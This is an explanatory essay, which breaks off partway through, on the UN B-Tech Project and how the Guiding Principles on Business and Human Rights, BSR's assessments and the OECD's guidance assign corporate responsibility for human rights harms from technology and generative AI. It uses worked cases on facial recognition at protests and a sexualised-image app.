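# The UN B-Tech Project: applying the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology and generative AI

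## What is the B-Tech Project, and what does it ask of technology companies?

The B-Tech Project is a programme of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). OHCHR launched it in 2019 to work out what the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights mean for companies that design, sell and run digital technology, and for the governments that regulate those companies or buy from them. Its early papers covered topics including social media, surveillance tools and gig-work platforms. In November 2023 the project turned to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. It kept its existing concepts, nearly all of which come from the Guiding Principles, which date from 2011.

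### The Guiding Principles

John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative on business and human rights, spent three years on research and consultation before he presented a framework to the UN Human Rights Council in 2008. Ruggie wrote in his final report that the Council had welcomed it unanimously. The *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) turn that framework into 31 principles with commentary, and the Council endorsed them on 16 June that year.

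The Guiding Principles rest on three pillars. The first is the state duty to protect, under which governments must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by third parties, including businesses. A state can breach its own obligations by failing to take these steps, though it is not responsible for everything a private company does. The second is the corporate responsibility to respect, under which a company should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm it is involved in. The third is access to remedy, which means that people who suffer abuse need a way to have it put right, whether through courts, other public bodies or a company's own complaints process.

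The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and Ruggie wrote into them that they create no new obligations under international law. The state duty already binds governments through existing human rights law, but the corporate responsibility is a standard of expected conduct. It applies everywhere, in addition to national law and regardless of whether the local government meets its own obligations. Legal liability remains a matter for national law, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring the Principles. OHCHR nonetheless calls them the authoritative global standard, citing the Council's unanimous vote and the support of businesses and others.

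The responsibility to respect human rights applies to companies of every size and sector. It covers all internationally recognised rights, including at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two international covenants that codify it and the core labour conventions. Companies cannot offset harm with good works, so a firm that gives free software to schools does not make up for a privacy abuse somewhere else.

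### Human rights due diligence

Human rights due diligence covers a company's risks to other people, whereas due diligence in a merger protects the buyer. A company may include it in ordinary risk management only if that process goes beyond risks to the company itself. Principles 17 to 21 set out the process, which starts from a public policy commitment approved at the company's most senior level.

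The company first identifies and assesses the harms it might be involved in, with help from human rights experts and the people at risk. If it cannot consult the people at risk, it should find a reasonable substitute, such as independent specialists or local human rights defenders. It then acts on what it found, which means giving someone the responsibility, budget and authority to change decisions. It tracks whether the response worked, using indicators and feedback from affected people. Finally, it communicates what it has done in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate. If the risks are severe, it should report formally.

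Companies should start all this early and repeat it before a product launch or entry into a new market, when conditions change (the commentary gives rising social tensions as an example), and periodically after that.

Companies cannot fix every harm at once, so under Principle 24 they should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and how hard it is to put right (irremediability). For example, a photo app that mislabels a million holiday pictures causes a harm of wide scope but almost no gravity, while a false match that puts one person in a police cell overnight affects few people but is grave and cannot be undone. Damage to the company's reputation does not count in the ranking. The Principles give no formula for weighing scale against scope. They treat severity as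 relative to the company's other impacts, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

A start-up may have simpler procedures than a large corporation, but if its product can do severe harm, it needs measures proportionate to that severity.

### Why OHCHR set up B-Tech

The Guiding Principles already applied to technology companies, but few people were using them. OHCHR's *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), a report to the Human Rights Council on how the Principles apply to technology companies, described government responses to digital harms as largely reactive and ad hoc. Some companies and investors wanted clearer guidance, but much of the sector had not engaged with the risks at all. In *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020), OHCHR had earlier cited Ruggie's diagnosis that, under globalisation, economic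 forces outpaced societies' capacity to manage the consequences, and saw a clear parallel in the speed of technological change.

OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019) gave the project three aims: to guide companies on responsible conduct in developing, selling and using technology, to guide policymakers on the right combination of regulation and incentives, and to develop workable models of remedy. The project's early work covered business models, the end use of products, remedy, and the duties of states.

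B-Tech provides practical guidance, policy recommendations and, on request, interpretive advice, and it consults with companies, civil society and policymakers, according to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff. It also hosts the Community of Practice, a confidential discussion group for technology companies. The project cannot open investigations, compel companies to hand over documents or impose penalties. Any influence its guidance has comes from persuasion and from governments and investors that choose to adopt it.

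Between July 2020 and May 2021, OHCHR issued ten "foundational papers". *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business* (Roehrl, 2024), a brief for a UN science forum, lists the date of each. Republished copies often carry later dates. For example, copies of papers that OHCHR wrote in September 2020 are dated 14 December 2020.

### When the business model is the risk

The July 2020 paper, OHCHR's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks*, came first and is the most ambitious of the ten. OHCHR argues that some harms follow from how a company makes money, rather than happening by accident. It divides a business model into the value proposition (what the company offers, and to whom), the value chain (how it delivers this, including how it gets and handles data) and the revenue model. A social media company that earns money from advertising has good commercial reasons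 to rank posts by how long they hold attention, but this ranking unintentionally promotes inflammatory and abusive content. OHCHR also cites gig-work platforms, whose profits, critics say, depend on workers without sick pay or the freedom to organise.

The remedy starts with fairly ordinary management. Companies should reward product and sales teams for preventing harm as well as for revenue, and should stress-test designs against the worst outcomes instead of optimising for the average user. Before entering a new country, they should ask whether weak legal protection or low digital literacy would make the risks worse. They should not lobby to undermine laws that would protect the people their business model puts at risk. OHCHR concludes that if such steps cannot prevent or mitigate the harm, the company must adapt or even transform the model, whether alone, with its industry, or because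 a regulator requires it.

Investors have the same responsibility to respect human rights as other businesses. OHCHR singles out venture capital and private equity firms, which can shape a start-up's business model while it is still forming, and expects them to examine human rights risks before they invest.

A business model is not unacceptable just because it carries an inherent risk, but the company has to show that it is taking "reasonable steps". The paper is vague about what counts as reasonable, and OHCHR concedes that companies, governments and civil society have not yet agreed on it. If a platform calls an adjustment to its ranking system reasonable and a critic replies that only ending targeted advertising would be enough, the paper gives no way to decide who is right. Rights can also conflict with each other. For example, a message board that guarantees anonymity protects its users'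 privacy, but that anonymity makes it harder to find those who incite violence.

### From end use to responsibility

Most harm from digital products occurs when someone uses them, often a customer the developer has never met. OHCHR's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) advises companies to consider every human right and every stage from design to licensing, then concentrate on the most serious, widespread or lasting harms. Companies should consult outside stakeholders before setting those priorities and explain the choice to them afterwards. OHCHR's *Key characteristics of business respect for human rights* (2020) also warns against treating this work as a compliance exercise, since a company that takes it seriously will have to improve products and revisit its business model.

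What the company must then do depends on how it is involved in the harm. The Guiding Principles distinguish three kinds of involvement.

| Involvement | Meaning | Action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide remedy or cooperate in it |
| Contribute | The company's acts or omissions, alongside or through another party, help bring the harm about | Stop or prevent the contribution, and use leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Provide remedy or cooperate in it |
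| Directly linked | The company has not contributed, but a business relationship connects its operations, products or services to the harm | Use leverage to prevent or reduce the harm; if that fails, consider ending the relationship | No expectation to provide remedy, though the company may help |

Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of the party causing the harm. A company with too little leverage can try to build more, for example by offering training or acting jointly with others. A company with none is still involved in the harm but has fewer options. Before ending the relationship, it should consider whether leaving would itself hurt people. If the relationship is crucial to its business and it stays, it must be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm and must accept the consequences, including legal ones. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company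 needs to see change.

The distinction between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters most, because companies are expected to help remedy harms they contribute to, but not those they are only directly linked to. OHCHR's most detailed account of the distinction concerns banks. In *BankTrack request advice from OHCHR on application of UN Guiding Principles* (March 2017), Brightwell and Missbach asked on behalf of two campaign groups how to tell which applies to a lender. OHCHR replied that a bank contributes to a harm only if its conduct made the harm more likely, and that a trivial effect does not count. A bank that finances a construction project with clear risks of forced displacement may contribute to the displacement if it knew or should have known of the risk and took no steps to make its client deal with it. A bank that learns of an abuse linked to its loan could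 also come to contribute to it by failing, over time, to take reasonable steps.

OHCHR's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) applies the test to technology. A company may be causing or contributing to a harm even when a third party uses its product to inflict it. OHCHR later defined a technology company's "own activities" to include design, development, marketing, sale or licensing, and deployment, so a vendor cannot treat everything after delivery as someone else's conduct.

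### Facial recognition at a protest

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union and 40 other groups demanded that Amazon stop letting governments use Rekognition, its facial recognition tool. Meyer (2018) reported in *Amazon and Google Are Cultivating Quiet Ties With Police and Military* that the city of Orlando was already a customer, and that Amazon promoted the tool as able to monitor faces at "crowded events" and in public places. The groups objected to Amazon supplying the tool to police in general.

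Suppose a vendor sells software for finding missing children to a police force. Before the sale, it checks the force's record, finds nothing alarming, and adds a licence term banning use at demonstrations. The police break the ban, film a peaceful march, match the faces against identity photographs and visit the marchers at home. The police cause the harm to the marchers' privacy and right of peaceful assembly, and the vendor is directly linked to it because its product did the matching. The vendor need not compensate the marchers, but it should use whatever leverage it has to press the force to stop. It could suspend access if the software runs on its own servers, withhold updates, or join other suppliers in taking the matter to the city government.

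The case for contribution would be stronger if the vendor's sales staff had pitched the software for monitoring crowds, because its marketing would have encouraged the harmful use. It would be stronger still if the vendor's engineers had built a feature that checks live video of a march against a list of known activists, because the design would have made the abuse easier and faster. The vendor's knowledge also matters. If the press had reported that the force was tracking protesters, the vendor should have known, and selling the software without safeguards after such reports would be much like the bank's loan to the displacement project.

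Even a vendor that was not at fault at the time of sale moves from being directly linked to the harm towards contributing to it if it hears about the march, raises no objection, keeps supplying updates and training, and then renews the contract. OHCHR sets no deadline for that shift. Its advice to the banks always pairs knowledge with a failure to act, so a vendor that finds out and promptly does what it can is still directly linked rather than contributing.

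A vendor that has contributed to the harm must end its own part in it, for instance by disabling the crowd feature, and use its leverage against any harm the police continue to cause. It must also provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. For the marchers, that might mean deleting their face data, helping to overturn a wrongful arrest, apologizing or paying compensation. The police keep their full share of the responsibility. The vendor could also cause a separate harm by itself, for example by collecting people's photographs to train its software without a lawful basis.

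In June 2020, during mass protests against racism, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon announced that they would pause facial recognition sales to US police. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US police are using facial recognition technology at protests* welcomed the step as long overdue. Under the test, a pause limits future involvement but does not help people the police had already identified.

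The weak point of this test is that the vendor is the first to classify its own conduct, and it has an obvious interest in choosing "directly linked". The decisive facts are in sales presentations, contracts and usage logs, which the vendor and the police have but the marchers do not.

### Remedy and complaints

Four papers from January 2021 cover remedy for harm. The introductory paper, OHCHR's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), says that the people who suffered the harm are the best judges of whether a remedy works. OHCHR's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) covers companies' own complaints processes, which are often the quickest route to remedy and also give early warning of problems in a product. These processes should cover the range of rights the company can affect, so a form for reporting offensive posts is not enough.

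Principle 31 sets out eight criteria for complaints processes. They should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning, and those run by companies should also be based on dialogue with the people they serve. Accessibility is hard to achieve for surveillance technology. A protester who never learns that software picked her out of a crowd doesn't know she has grounds to complain, and the vendor has no direct relationship with her through which to tell her.

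Under the Principles, company processes cannot replace courts or trade unions. In a companion paper on the "remedy ecosystem", OHCHR describes effective courts as a critical element of any system that works. In another, on the needs of affected people, OHCHR argues that nobody should expect complainants to put their grievance in legal or human rights terms, and notes that fear for personal safety can keep people from seeking a remedy at all.

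OHCHR has not always been precise about who owes remedy. In one paragraph of its 2022 report, OHCHR expects remedial action wherever harm has occurred in connection with a company's products or services, which would include companies that are only directly linked to the harm. Elsewhere in the report, it keeps to the narrower rule that the Council endorsed in Principle 22, which calls for remediation when a company has caused or contributed to the harm.

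### What states owe

The police force in the example is part of the state, so the state has its own obligations as both user and buyer of the software. The last foundational paper, OHCHR's *Bridging governance gaps in the age of technology* (May 2021), covers the state duty to protect. OHCHR recommends a "smart mix" of measures, the Guiding Principles' term for combining binding and voluntary, national and international tools. It says governments should write the expectation of human rights due diligence into their rules for technology companies and use their position as customers and funders to insist on it. Departments that buy technology and those that regulate it should also pursue compatible policies.

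Public purchasing may be the most immediate of these tools, since a government can put conditions in a contract without a new theory of corporate liability. OHCHR notes that the state has significant leverage as a buyer and suggests, for example, that it press suppliers for public health apps that protect privacy. OHCHR also reports that some governments have made access to export credit depend partly on a company's due diligence.

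States can also do harm when they regulate in the name of protection, and the May 2021 paper warns them against rolling back rights. Participants in consultations for the 2022 report gave OHCHR examples: vague definitions, heavy personal liability for company staff, and orders to remove content on short deadlines or by automated means without safeguards. They also raised concerns about the sale and use of facial recognition by public agencies and private firms.

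The Human Rights Council had requested that report, and OHCHR drew on 37 written submissions, a two-day expert consultation in March 2022 and B-Tech's papers to write it. OHCHR found that more technology companies were publishing human rights policies, and that some had released impact assessments of particular products. But companies were wearing out the same few civil society organisations with repeated requests for advice, and many companies had no direct contact with the groups most at risk in the global South. Surveillance companies were becoming less transparent. According to the submissions, technology companies published so little detail about how they carry out due diligence that outsiders had difficulty judging whether it works.

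## Which human rights does the taxonomy say generative AI puts at risk?

OHCHR published its *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* in November 2023, after six months of research and consultation. In the Fortune article *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*, Lazzaro (2024) describes the taxonomy as a supplement to B-Tech's main paper on generative AI, covering ten human rights that the technology may harm. OHCHR argues that the gravest harms of generative AI are to rights that states have already agreed to protect. If so, governments and companies can apply existing standards to chatbots and image generators without first agreeing on a new moral code.

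OHCHR prefers the language of rights to words such as "safe" and "ethical". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* reproduces B-Tech's reasons: rights direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, come with agreed norms for judging those harms, and give companies, regulators and campaigners a shared vocabulary. Many companies have ethical principles for AI that name fairness, accountability and transparency, but BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) describes wide differences in what the principles mean and how companies apply them. BSR, a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, worked with B-Tech on all three of the 2023 papers and based its assessment on them.

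### The ten rights

Each entry in the taxonomy briefly summarizes a right, cites the legal articles that establish it, and gives examples of how generative AI could harm it. The taxonomy includes nearly 50 examples, an average of about five per right.

For each right, the table gives a legal source and one example of the risk. The examples come from BSR's assessment and are mostly hypothetical. ICCPR is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), and ICESCR is its companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

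| Right | Legal source | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | ICCPR 6, 7 and 9 | A criminal imitates the voice of a victim's relative to lure the victim to an assault |
| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | ICCPR 26 | A tool that screens CVs favours men over similarly qualified women |
| Owning property | Universal Declaration 17 | Fraudsters use a model to write phishing messages |
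| Privacy | ICCPR 17 | A chatbot reveals addresses and bank details from its training data |
| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | ICCPR 18 and 19 | A mental health companion app draws on a user's past conversations to sell them medicines |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | ICCPR 19 | A tax chatbot gives the wrong filing dates |
| Taking part in public affairs | ICCPR 25 | Fake recordings of opposition leaders reduce turnout at an election |
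| Work and gaining a living | ICESCR 6 and 7 | An insurer installs a customer service chatbot and hires fewer call centre workers |
| Rights of the child | Convention on the Rights of the Child | Users combine real children's faces with nude bodies |
| Culture, art and science | ICESCR 15 | An image generator trained on an artist's work produces pictures in the same style |

Harm to one of these rights can be legal. The human right of authors protects their personal link to their work and their claim to adequate payment for it, and BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) points out that this protection does not always coincide with national intellectual property law. An artist whose style is imitated, for example, could have a human rights complaint even where copyright law allows the imitation.

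### One risk under three rights

Generative models tend to perform worse in low-resource languages, which are scarce in their training data. OHCHR lists this weakness under the rights to equality, culture and free expression.

BSR's assessment includes a hypothetical case of this kind. A data supplier puts some Standard Arabic into a training set but too little Palestinian Arabic. The developer tests and adjusts its model for English, other European languages and Standard Arabic. Another company builds a chatbot on the model and advertises it as intelligent in any language. Palestinian public bodies use the chatbot to advise people on government benefits without checking its accuracy in Palestinian Arabic. The chatbot regularly invents application procedures, so people wait longer for health insurance or other support.

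Each of the three rights concerns a different problem here. Equality concerns whether Palestinian Arabic speakers get worse answers than other users. Access to information concerns whether they get correct answers, which would matter even if the chatbot served everyone equally badly. Culture concerns whether they can keep using their own form of the language or must switch to another to get decent service.

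This overlap is legally sound, since one event can violate several rights. But it means the taxonomy contains fewer than 50 separate risks, and the number of examples under a right is a poor measure of how much that right is at risk. BSR lists the problem only under equality, which is tidier, but a company working from that heading might measure the gap between languages and never check whether its advice on benefits was correct.

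### Old risks and new ones

OHCHR distinguishes between existing risks that generative AI increases and new kinds of risk. Most of the harms in the table already existed. Fraudsters impersonated relatives and political campaigns spread forgeries long before 2023, but generative AI has made it cheaper to do both convincingly and in bulk. A chatbot that discloses bank details from its training data is closer to a new kind of risk, because it can do so without anyone having decided to keep those details on file or release them.

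The distinction matters because existing law can deal with a cheaper forgery fairly easily, while new kinds of risk are a harder test of OHCHR's thesis. In a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the legal scholar Yuval Shany lists concerns that human rights law cannot fully capture what is unique to AI systems, such as their opacity and lack of humanity, and that lawyers could overload norms written for very different purposes.

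BSR comes close to OHCHR's position, since it considers the vast majority of impacts on people and society to be human rights impacts. But it warns that a framework built mainly around individuals may not be enough to assess effects on society as a whole. For example, if millions of people stopped checking what they read because chatbots sound confident, each would lose a little independence of thought. The harm to any one person would look minor, but public debate could suffer badly.

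The thesis is convincing as a claim about which harms matter and why, but much less useful for working out how a model came to produce a harm. BSR tries to address this by tracing each risk back through data suppliers, model developers, product developers, deployers and users, as in the Palestinian Arabic case.

### Which risks have already occurred

OHCHR took its examples mostly from 2023 press reports, when ChatGPT was about a year old. In February 2025, BSR wrote that generative AI products had already produced many harmful outputs and cited several cases.

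The most serious cases involve users who killed themselves after conversations with companion chatbots. These deaths concern the right to freedom from physical and psychological harm, though their timing does not show that a chatbot caused any of them. BSR also reports a sharp increase in the number of apps that "undress" women in photographs after the release of open-source image models. The link to generative AI is clear in this case because the apps are designed to produce such images.

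The evidence on false information is more ambiguous. BSR cites a tribunal that held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount. The case shows that a chatbot's wrong answers can cost people money, but this chatbot may not have used generative AI. The customer consulted it in November 2022, when few companies had deployed generative models. BSR wrote only that generative AI "may" reduce job opportunities.

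### Errors and omissions

The taxonomy contains at least two mistakes in its legal references. It attributes a right to "the best attainable state of physical and mental health" to Article 16 of the ICCPR, which is about recognition as a person before the law. The health wording comes from Article 16 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a regional treaty, as the African Court's *Article 16* confirms. OHCHR also quotes a resolution on freedom of information and dates it to 1949, but the UN General Assembly adopted *Calling of an International Conference on Freedom of Information* (1946) on 14 December 1946.

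Neither mistake undermines the thesis. Article 12 of the ICESCR, a global treaty, does recognize a right to health. But OHCHR recommends rights over ethics partly because rights come with agreed norms, and a company that copied the reference into its policy would be citing the wrong right. BSR's guide to impact assessment contains similar mistakes, such as citing Article 15 of the ICCPR, which forbids retroactive criminal punishment, for the right to take part in cultural life.

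Many of the internationally recognised rights that BSR's guide lists as most relevant to technology have no entry of their own in the taxonomy. They include the rights to a fair trial, health, education, social security and asylum, as well as freedom of assembly and freedom from arbitrary arrest. These omissions matter in practice because BSR expects especially high impacts where public bodies and companies use generative AI in criminal justice, immigration, welfare, health care and education. A welfare office that used the ten entries as a checklist could assess its chatbot for bias and privacy without specifically considering the right to social security.

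OHCHR says the taxonomy is not exhaustive. B-Tech's stated purpose was to draw more attention to human rights in the development and use of generative AI, and a list of ten rights with recent, recognisable examples serves that purpose well. But BSR warns that assessments that rely only on an existing taxonomy are more likely to miss relevant harms, and recommends starting from all recognised rights. An OHCHR official interviewed for *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), said the implications for human rights also depend on the type of tool, the sector and the wider context, such as the state of the rule of law in a country.

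OHCHR's 2023 paper mentions autonomous systems and the use of generative AI in armed conflict only in passing. This is understandable, since the tools it covered mostly produced text and images on request, but the gap has become more serious. By February 2025, BSR listed direct operation of computers among the uses of generative AI. Its assessment has a separate entry for failures of critical systems, such as a control panel that misreads an operator's instruction and cuts off the electricity, or a weapon that discharges accidentally. BSR also calls for enhanced due diligence in places affected by conflict, where severe abuses are more likely.

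BSR's guide includes the right to a healthy environment, but its assessment still leaves gaps. None of the 18 risks it lists is environmental, and it does not cover suppliers of hardware and infrastructure.

### How BSR ranks the risks

The taxonomy does not rank its risks by severity or likelihood, so a company that finds 20 of them in its product cannot tell from it where to start. BSR's guide supplies a method, in seven steps:

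1. Define what the assessment covers, such as a model, a feature or a sale.
2. Get the support of the teams that will take part or use the findings.
3. Gather evidence, including the results of technical tests.
4. Consult staff, outside experts and, where possible, the people at risk.
5. Go through the full list of rights one by one and write down specific impacts on each.
6. Assess the impacts and set priorities.
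7. Decide how to respond, given the company's involvement in the harm and its leverage.

Throughout, BSR pays particular attention to vulnerable groups, including people who face discrimination in law, in social practice or through circumstances such as poverty, and people who have to stay hidden, such as undocumented migrants.

For the sixth step, BSR combines the three elements of severity from the Guiding Principles with likelihood and calls the result "salience". It grades each on a five-point scale, which companies can adapt.

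| Criterion | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Smallest share of the relevant population | A majority | A significant part or all |
| Scale | Indirect or minimal harm | Direct or serious harm | Irreversible harm |
| Remediability | Remedy would restore people's earlier position | Remedy may help to restore it | Remedy will not restore it |
| Likelihood | 0–10% | 40–70% | 90–100% |

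BSR allows companies to turn these levels into numbers but gives no formula for combining them, and adding them up can produce a misleading ranking. With levels numbered from one to five, a small chance that a chatbot encourages one user's suicide might score one for scope, five for scale, five for remediability and one for likelihood, a total of 12. An image generator that almost always draws chief executives as white men might score five, one, three and five on the same measures, a total of 14. The risk of stereotyping would then rank above the risk of suicide, even though the Guiding Principles give priority to harms that delay would make irreversible.

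Given BSR's idea of cumulative impact, the generator's score for scale may be too low. A single stereotyped picture does little harm, but millions of them over several years could contribute to discrimination or even violence. Other weaknesses of the scales are that scope depends on which population the company considers relevant, and that irreversibility counts under both scale and remediability. BSR describes the assessment of human rights impacts as "more of an art than a science" and advises companies not to let numbers override professional judgement.

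Ranking also does not settle what to do when protecting one right restricts another. BSR gives the example of a model that refuses to produce the phrase "I will kill you", which suits an educational chatbot for children but obstructs a novelist. Because no human right outranks the others, BSR asks whether a restriction has a legitimate purpose, whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it, and whether it discriminates. The company should then preserve as much of both rights as it can. Here, that favours filtering the phrase in the children's product over banning it in the underlying model.

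BSR grouped the 18 risks in its own assessment of the generative AI industry under six categories of rights that it considered especially salient based on its earlier work. It did not rank them on the five-point scales because it found that scope would almost always be very large, with potentially billions of people affected, while the gravity of a harm and the chance of repairing it would vary from case to case. It also thought estimates of likelihood less informative for a whole industry than for a specific product. The six categories do not include children's rights or participation in public affairs, which have their own entries in the taxonomy. BSR covers sexual images of children under privacy and fake recordings at elections under access to information.

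Companies therefore have to rank the risks themselves for each product. Outsiders can seldom check the results because, as BSR acknowledges, few human rights assessments of AI have been published in full.

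## What does B-Tech say developers, deployers and states should do about generative AI?

B-Tech published its main advice on generative AI in 2023. In September it issued a short statement on how governments should regulate the technology, and in November it published the guidance paper *Advancing Responsible Development and Deployment of Generative AI*, which the taxonomy supplements. OHCHR and other UN experts have since extended the advice to companies and governments that buy AI.

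### The 2023 statement and guidance paper

B-Tech wrote the September statement mainly for lawmakers. In the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023), it recommends that AI rules make companies consider the full range of human rights, because generative AI has so many applications. The rules should also make companies deal consistently with the most severe risks, and should cover a company's suppliers and the eventual uses of its products. Governments should back the rules with incentives and enforcement, and give people who suffer harm an easy and direct route to remedy.

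By November, governments and international bodies had launched a large number of AI governance initiatives. B-Tech's complaint, in a passage that Roehrl quotes, was that these "have tended not to incorporate the due diligence expectations" in existing standards for business. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the project's three headline findings:

- States and companies should focus on impacts on internationally agreed human rights.
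- The Guiding Principles offer guidance on building several layers of governance, which together cover companies across the whole value chain.
- Thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, will provide an important basis for managing risk in the rest of the chain.

B-Tech divides the value chain into three groups, which match a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Roehrl lists who belongs to each. Suppliers of knowledge and resources include content creators, data annotators, hardware manufacturers and providers of digital infrastructure. Actors in an AI system's lifecycle include those who design, build, test, deploy or monitor it, and those who distribute it as open-source software. Users and operators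 include businesses, states and private individuals. A large technology company may belong to all three groups. A company's group does not determine how it is involved in a particular harm.

### Why developers come first

B-Tech's emphasis on foundation models makes sense because a few companies train models that thousands of others build on. A product can therefore inherit a defect that its maker never sees. A small app maker usually cannot inspect the training data or afford extensive tests, so its risk assessment depends on what the model's developer has found and disclosed. The developer can also fix some problems once for everybody, for instance by removing abusive images from the training data.

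The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wrote in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that because few companies design AI, purchasing departments have limited options and are often locked in to one vendor. The Working Group is a panel of independent experts that reports to the Human Rights Council and is separate from B-Tech.

But a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. In the Palestinian Arabic case, the developer could have published its test results for each dialect, but the public bodies would still have needed to check the chatbot's advice on benefits before relying on it.

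### The OECD's guidance

The OECD's due diligence guidance on responsible AI gives the most detailed examples of who is responsible for what. It was published on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Like the Guiding Principles, it is voluntary and uses the same three kinds of involvement in harm. The OECD (2026) describes its standards on business conduct as aligned with and complementary to the Guiding Principles.

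The OECD's standards also cover subjects beyond human rights. Governments that adhere to them maintain National Contact Points, offices that promote the standards and handle complaints that a company has breached them. B-Tech has no equivalent complaints system. The OECD considers its framework clearer than other AI risk frameworks, particularly on consulting the people affected and remedying harm.

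OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for stronger text, called the OECD guidance useful but was disappointed that it does not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD deliberately left out a definitive list so that the guidance would not go out of date. A company could reasonably take the list of harms from B-Tech's taxonomy and the worked examples from the OECD guidance.

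Three of those examples illustrate the involvement test:

- A company trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly telling them, and the model leaks the data in its answers. The company causes the harm to privacy.
- A company sells software that watches workers and flags negative remarks about their employer. The buyer, which has reportedly been in trouble for union busting, uses it to dismiss people it believes are organising. The seller contributes, because the intended use was likely to do harm, the safeguards were insufficient and the customer's record was a warning.
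- A company developing a skin cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing graphic pictures. The company is directly linked to that harm, but may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing.

In the OECD's variation on the surveillance example, a university gets the same software for a productivity study, then secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. Here the seller has not substantially facilitated the harm, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to worry.

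### A sexualised image of a real person

According to Roehrl, B-Tech's November paper mentions the increase in technology-enabled gender-based violence. The OECD's examples of grave harm include explicit images made to harass and blackmail someone. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to a photo-editing app, asks for a nude version and sends the result to people at her office. The app maker pays a developer to use its image model, which runs on the developer's servers. A cloud company hosts the app, and a venture capital fund owns part of the app maker.

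B-Tech's rules on end use and the Guiding Principles' expectations about action and remedy apply here as they did to the facial recognition vendor. The classification of each party below is inferred from these rules and expectations and from the OECD's examples.

| Party | Likely involvement | Action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Causes the harm | Delete the image and stop sharing it | Whatever national law requires |
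| App maker | Contributes, if it had no effective safeguards | Block such requests, delete stored copies and close the user's account | Provide remedy or cooperate in it |
| Model developer | Contributes, if it neglected a foreseeable misuse; otherwise directly linked | Strengthen the model's safeguards and make the app maker fix its product or lose access | Provide remedy or cooperate in it if it contributed; otherwise optional |
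| Cloud host | Directly linked | Press the app maker to act and consider suspending service | Optional |
| Investor | Directly linked | Use its votes and influence to press for safeguards | Optional |

The user is the main wrongdoer, but the corporate responsibility to respect human rights does not apply to private individuals, so the state has to deal with him through criminal and civil law. If a gossip website had made and published the image instead, it would be a business causing harm and would itself have to provide a remedy.

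It is debatable whether the app maker causes the harm or contributes to it. If the user had asked only for a new background and the app had removed the woman's clothes anyway, the app maker would clearly be the cause. Here the user asked for the nude image, so his request and the app's response together produced the harm. The app maker is still arguably the cause, since its software made the picture. The distinction matters little to the woman, because a company owes remedy in either case. It matters far more whether the app maker had tested its safeguards and the user found an unusual way around them. If so, the app maker might be only directly linked to the harm, at least until it learned of the weakness and failed to fix it.

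The developer can point out that it built a general image model that was not intended for undressing people. This resembles the university example. But the OECD wants companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and it treats numerous reports of misuse of similar systems as a sign that harm is likely. Given the spread of "undressing" apps that BSR reported in 2025, a developer can hardly claim that it did not foresee this misuse. Its classification therefore depends on its precautions. The OECD suggests content filters, limits on how many outputs a user can generate, fixed safe responses to certain requests, and checks on who the customers are. A developer that took such steps and enforced its contract with the app maker has a good case for being classified as directly linked to the harm, but one that sold access to anybody and ignored complaints does not.

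The cloud host is most like the bank in OHCHR's 2017 advice. Supplying general computing power only slightly affects whether this harm happens, but the host could come to contribute if the woman complained and the host renewed the contract without doing anything. The investor would be contributing if it had urged the founders to drop a filter because nude images were attracting customers. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* advises companies to identify their leverage before they choose what to do. The developer and the host have more leverage here because they can cut the app off within hours, whereas a fund with a small stake may have to persuade other shareholders.

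For the woman, remedy could include deleting the image and the uploaded photograph, help removing copies from other sites, an apology, compensation and a change to the app to prevent it from happening again. None of this can make her colleagues forget the picture. If both the app maker and the developer contributed, each should remedy its own contribution, and the OECD insists that no company should shift its responsibility to others. But there is no formula for dividing the cost, so she may have to pursue two companies that blame each other.

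### Models that anyone can download

The test is much harder to apply if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, because the app maker then runs its own copy. The developer cannot see the requests, add a filter or withdraw access, and may not know that the app exists. Licence terms can forbid sexualised images of real people, but the OECD acknowledges that enforcing them may be difficult for fully open systems.

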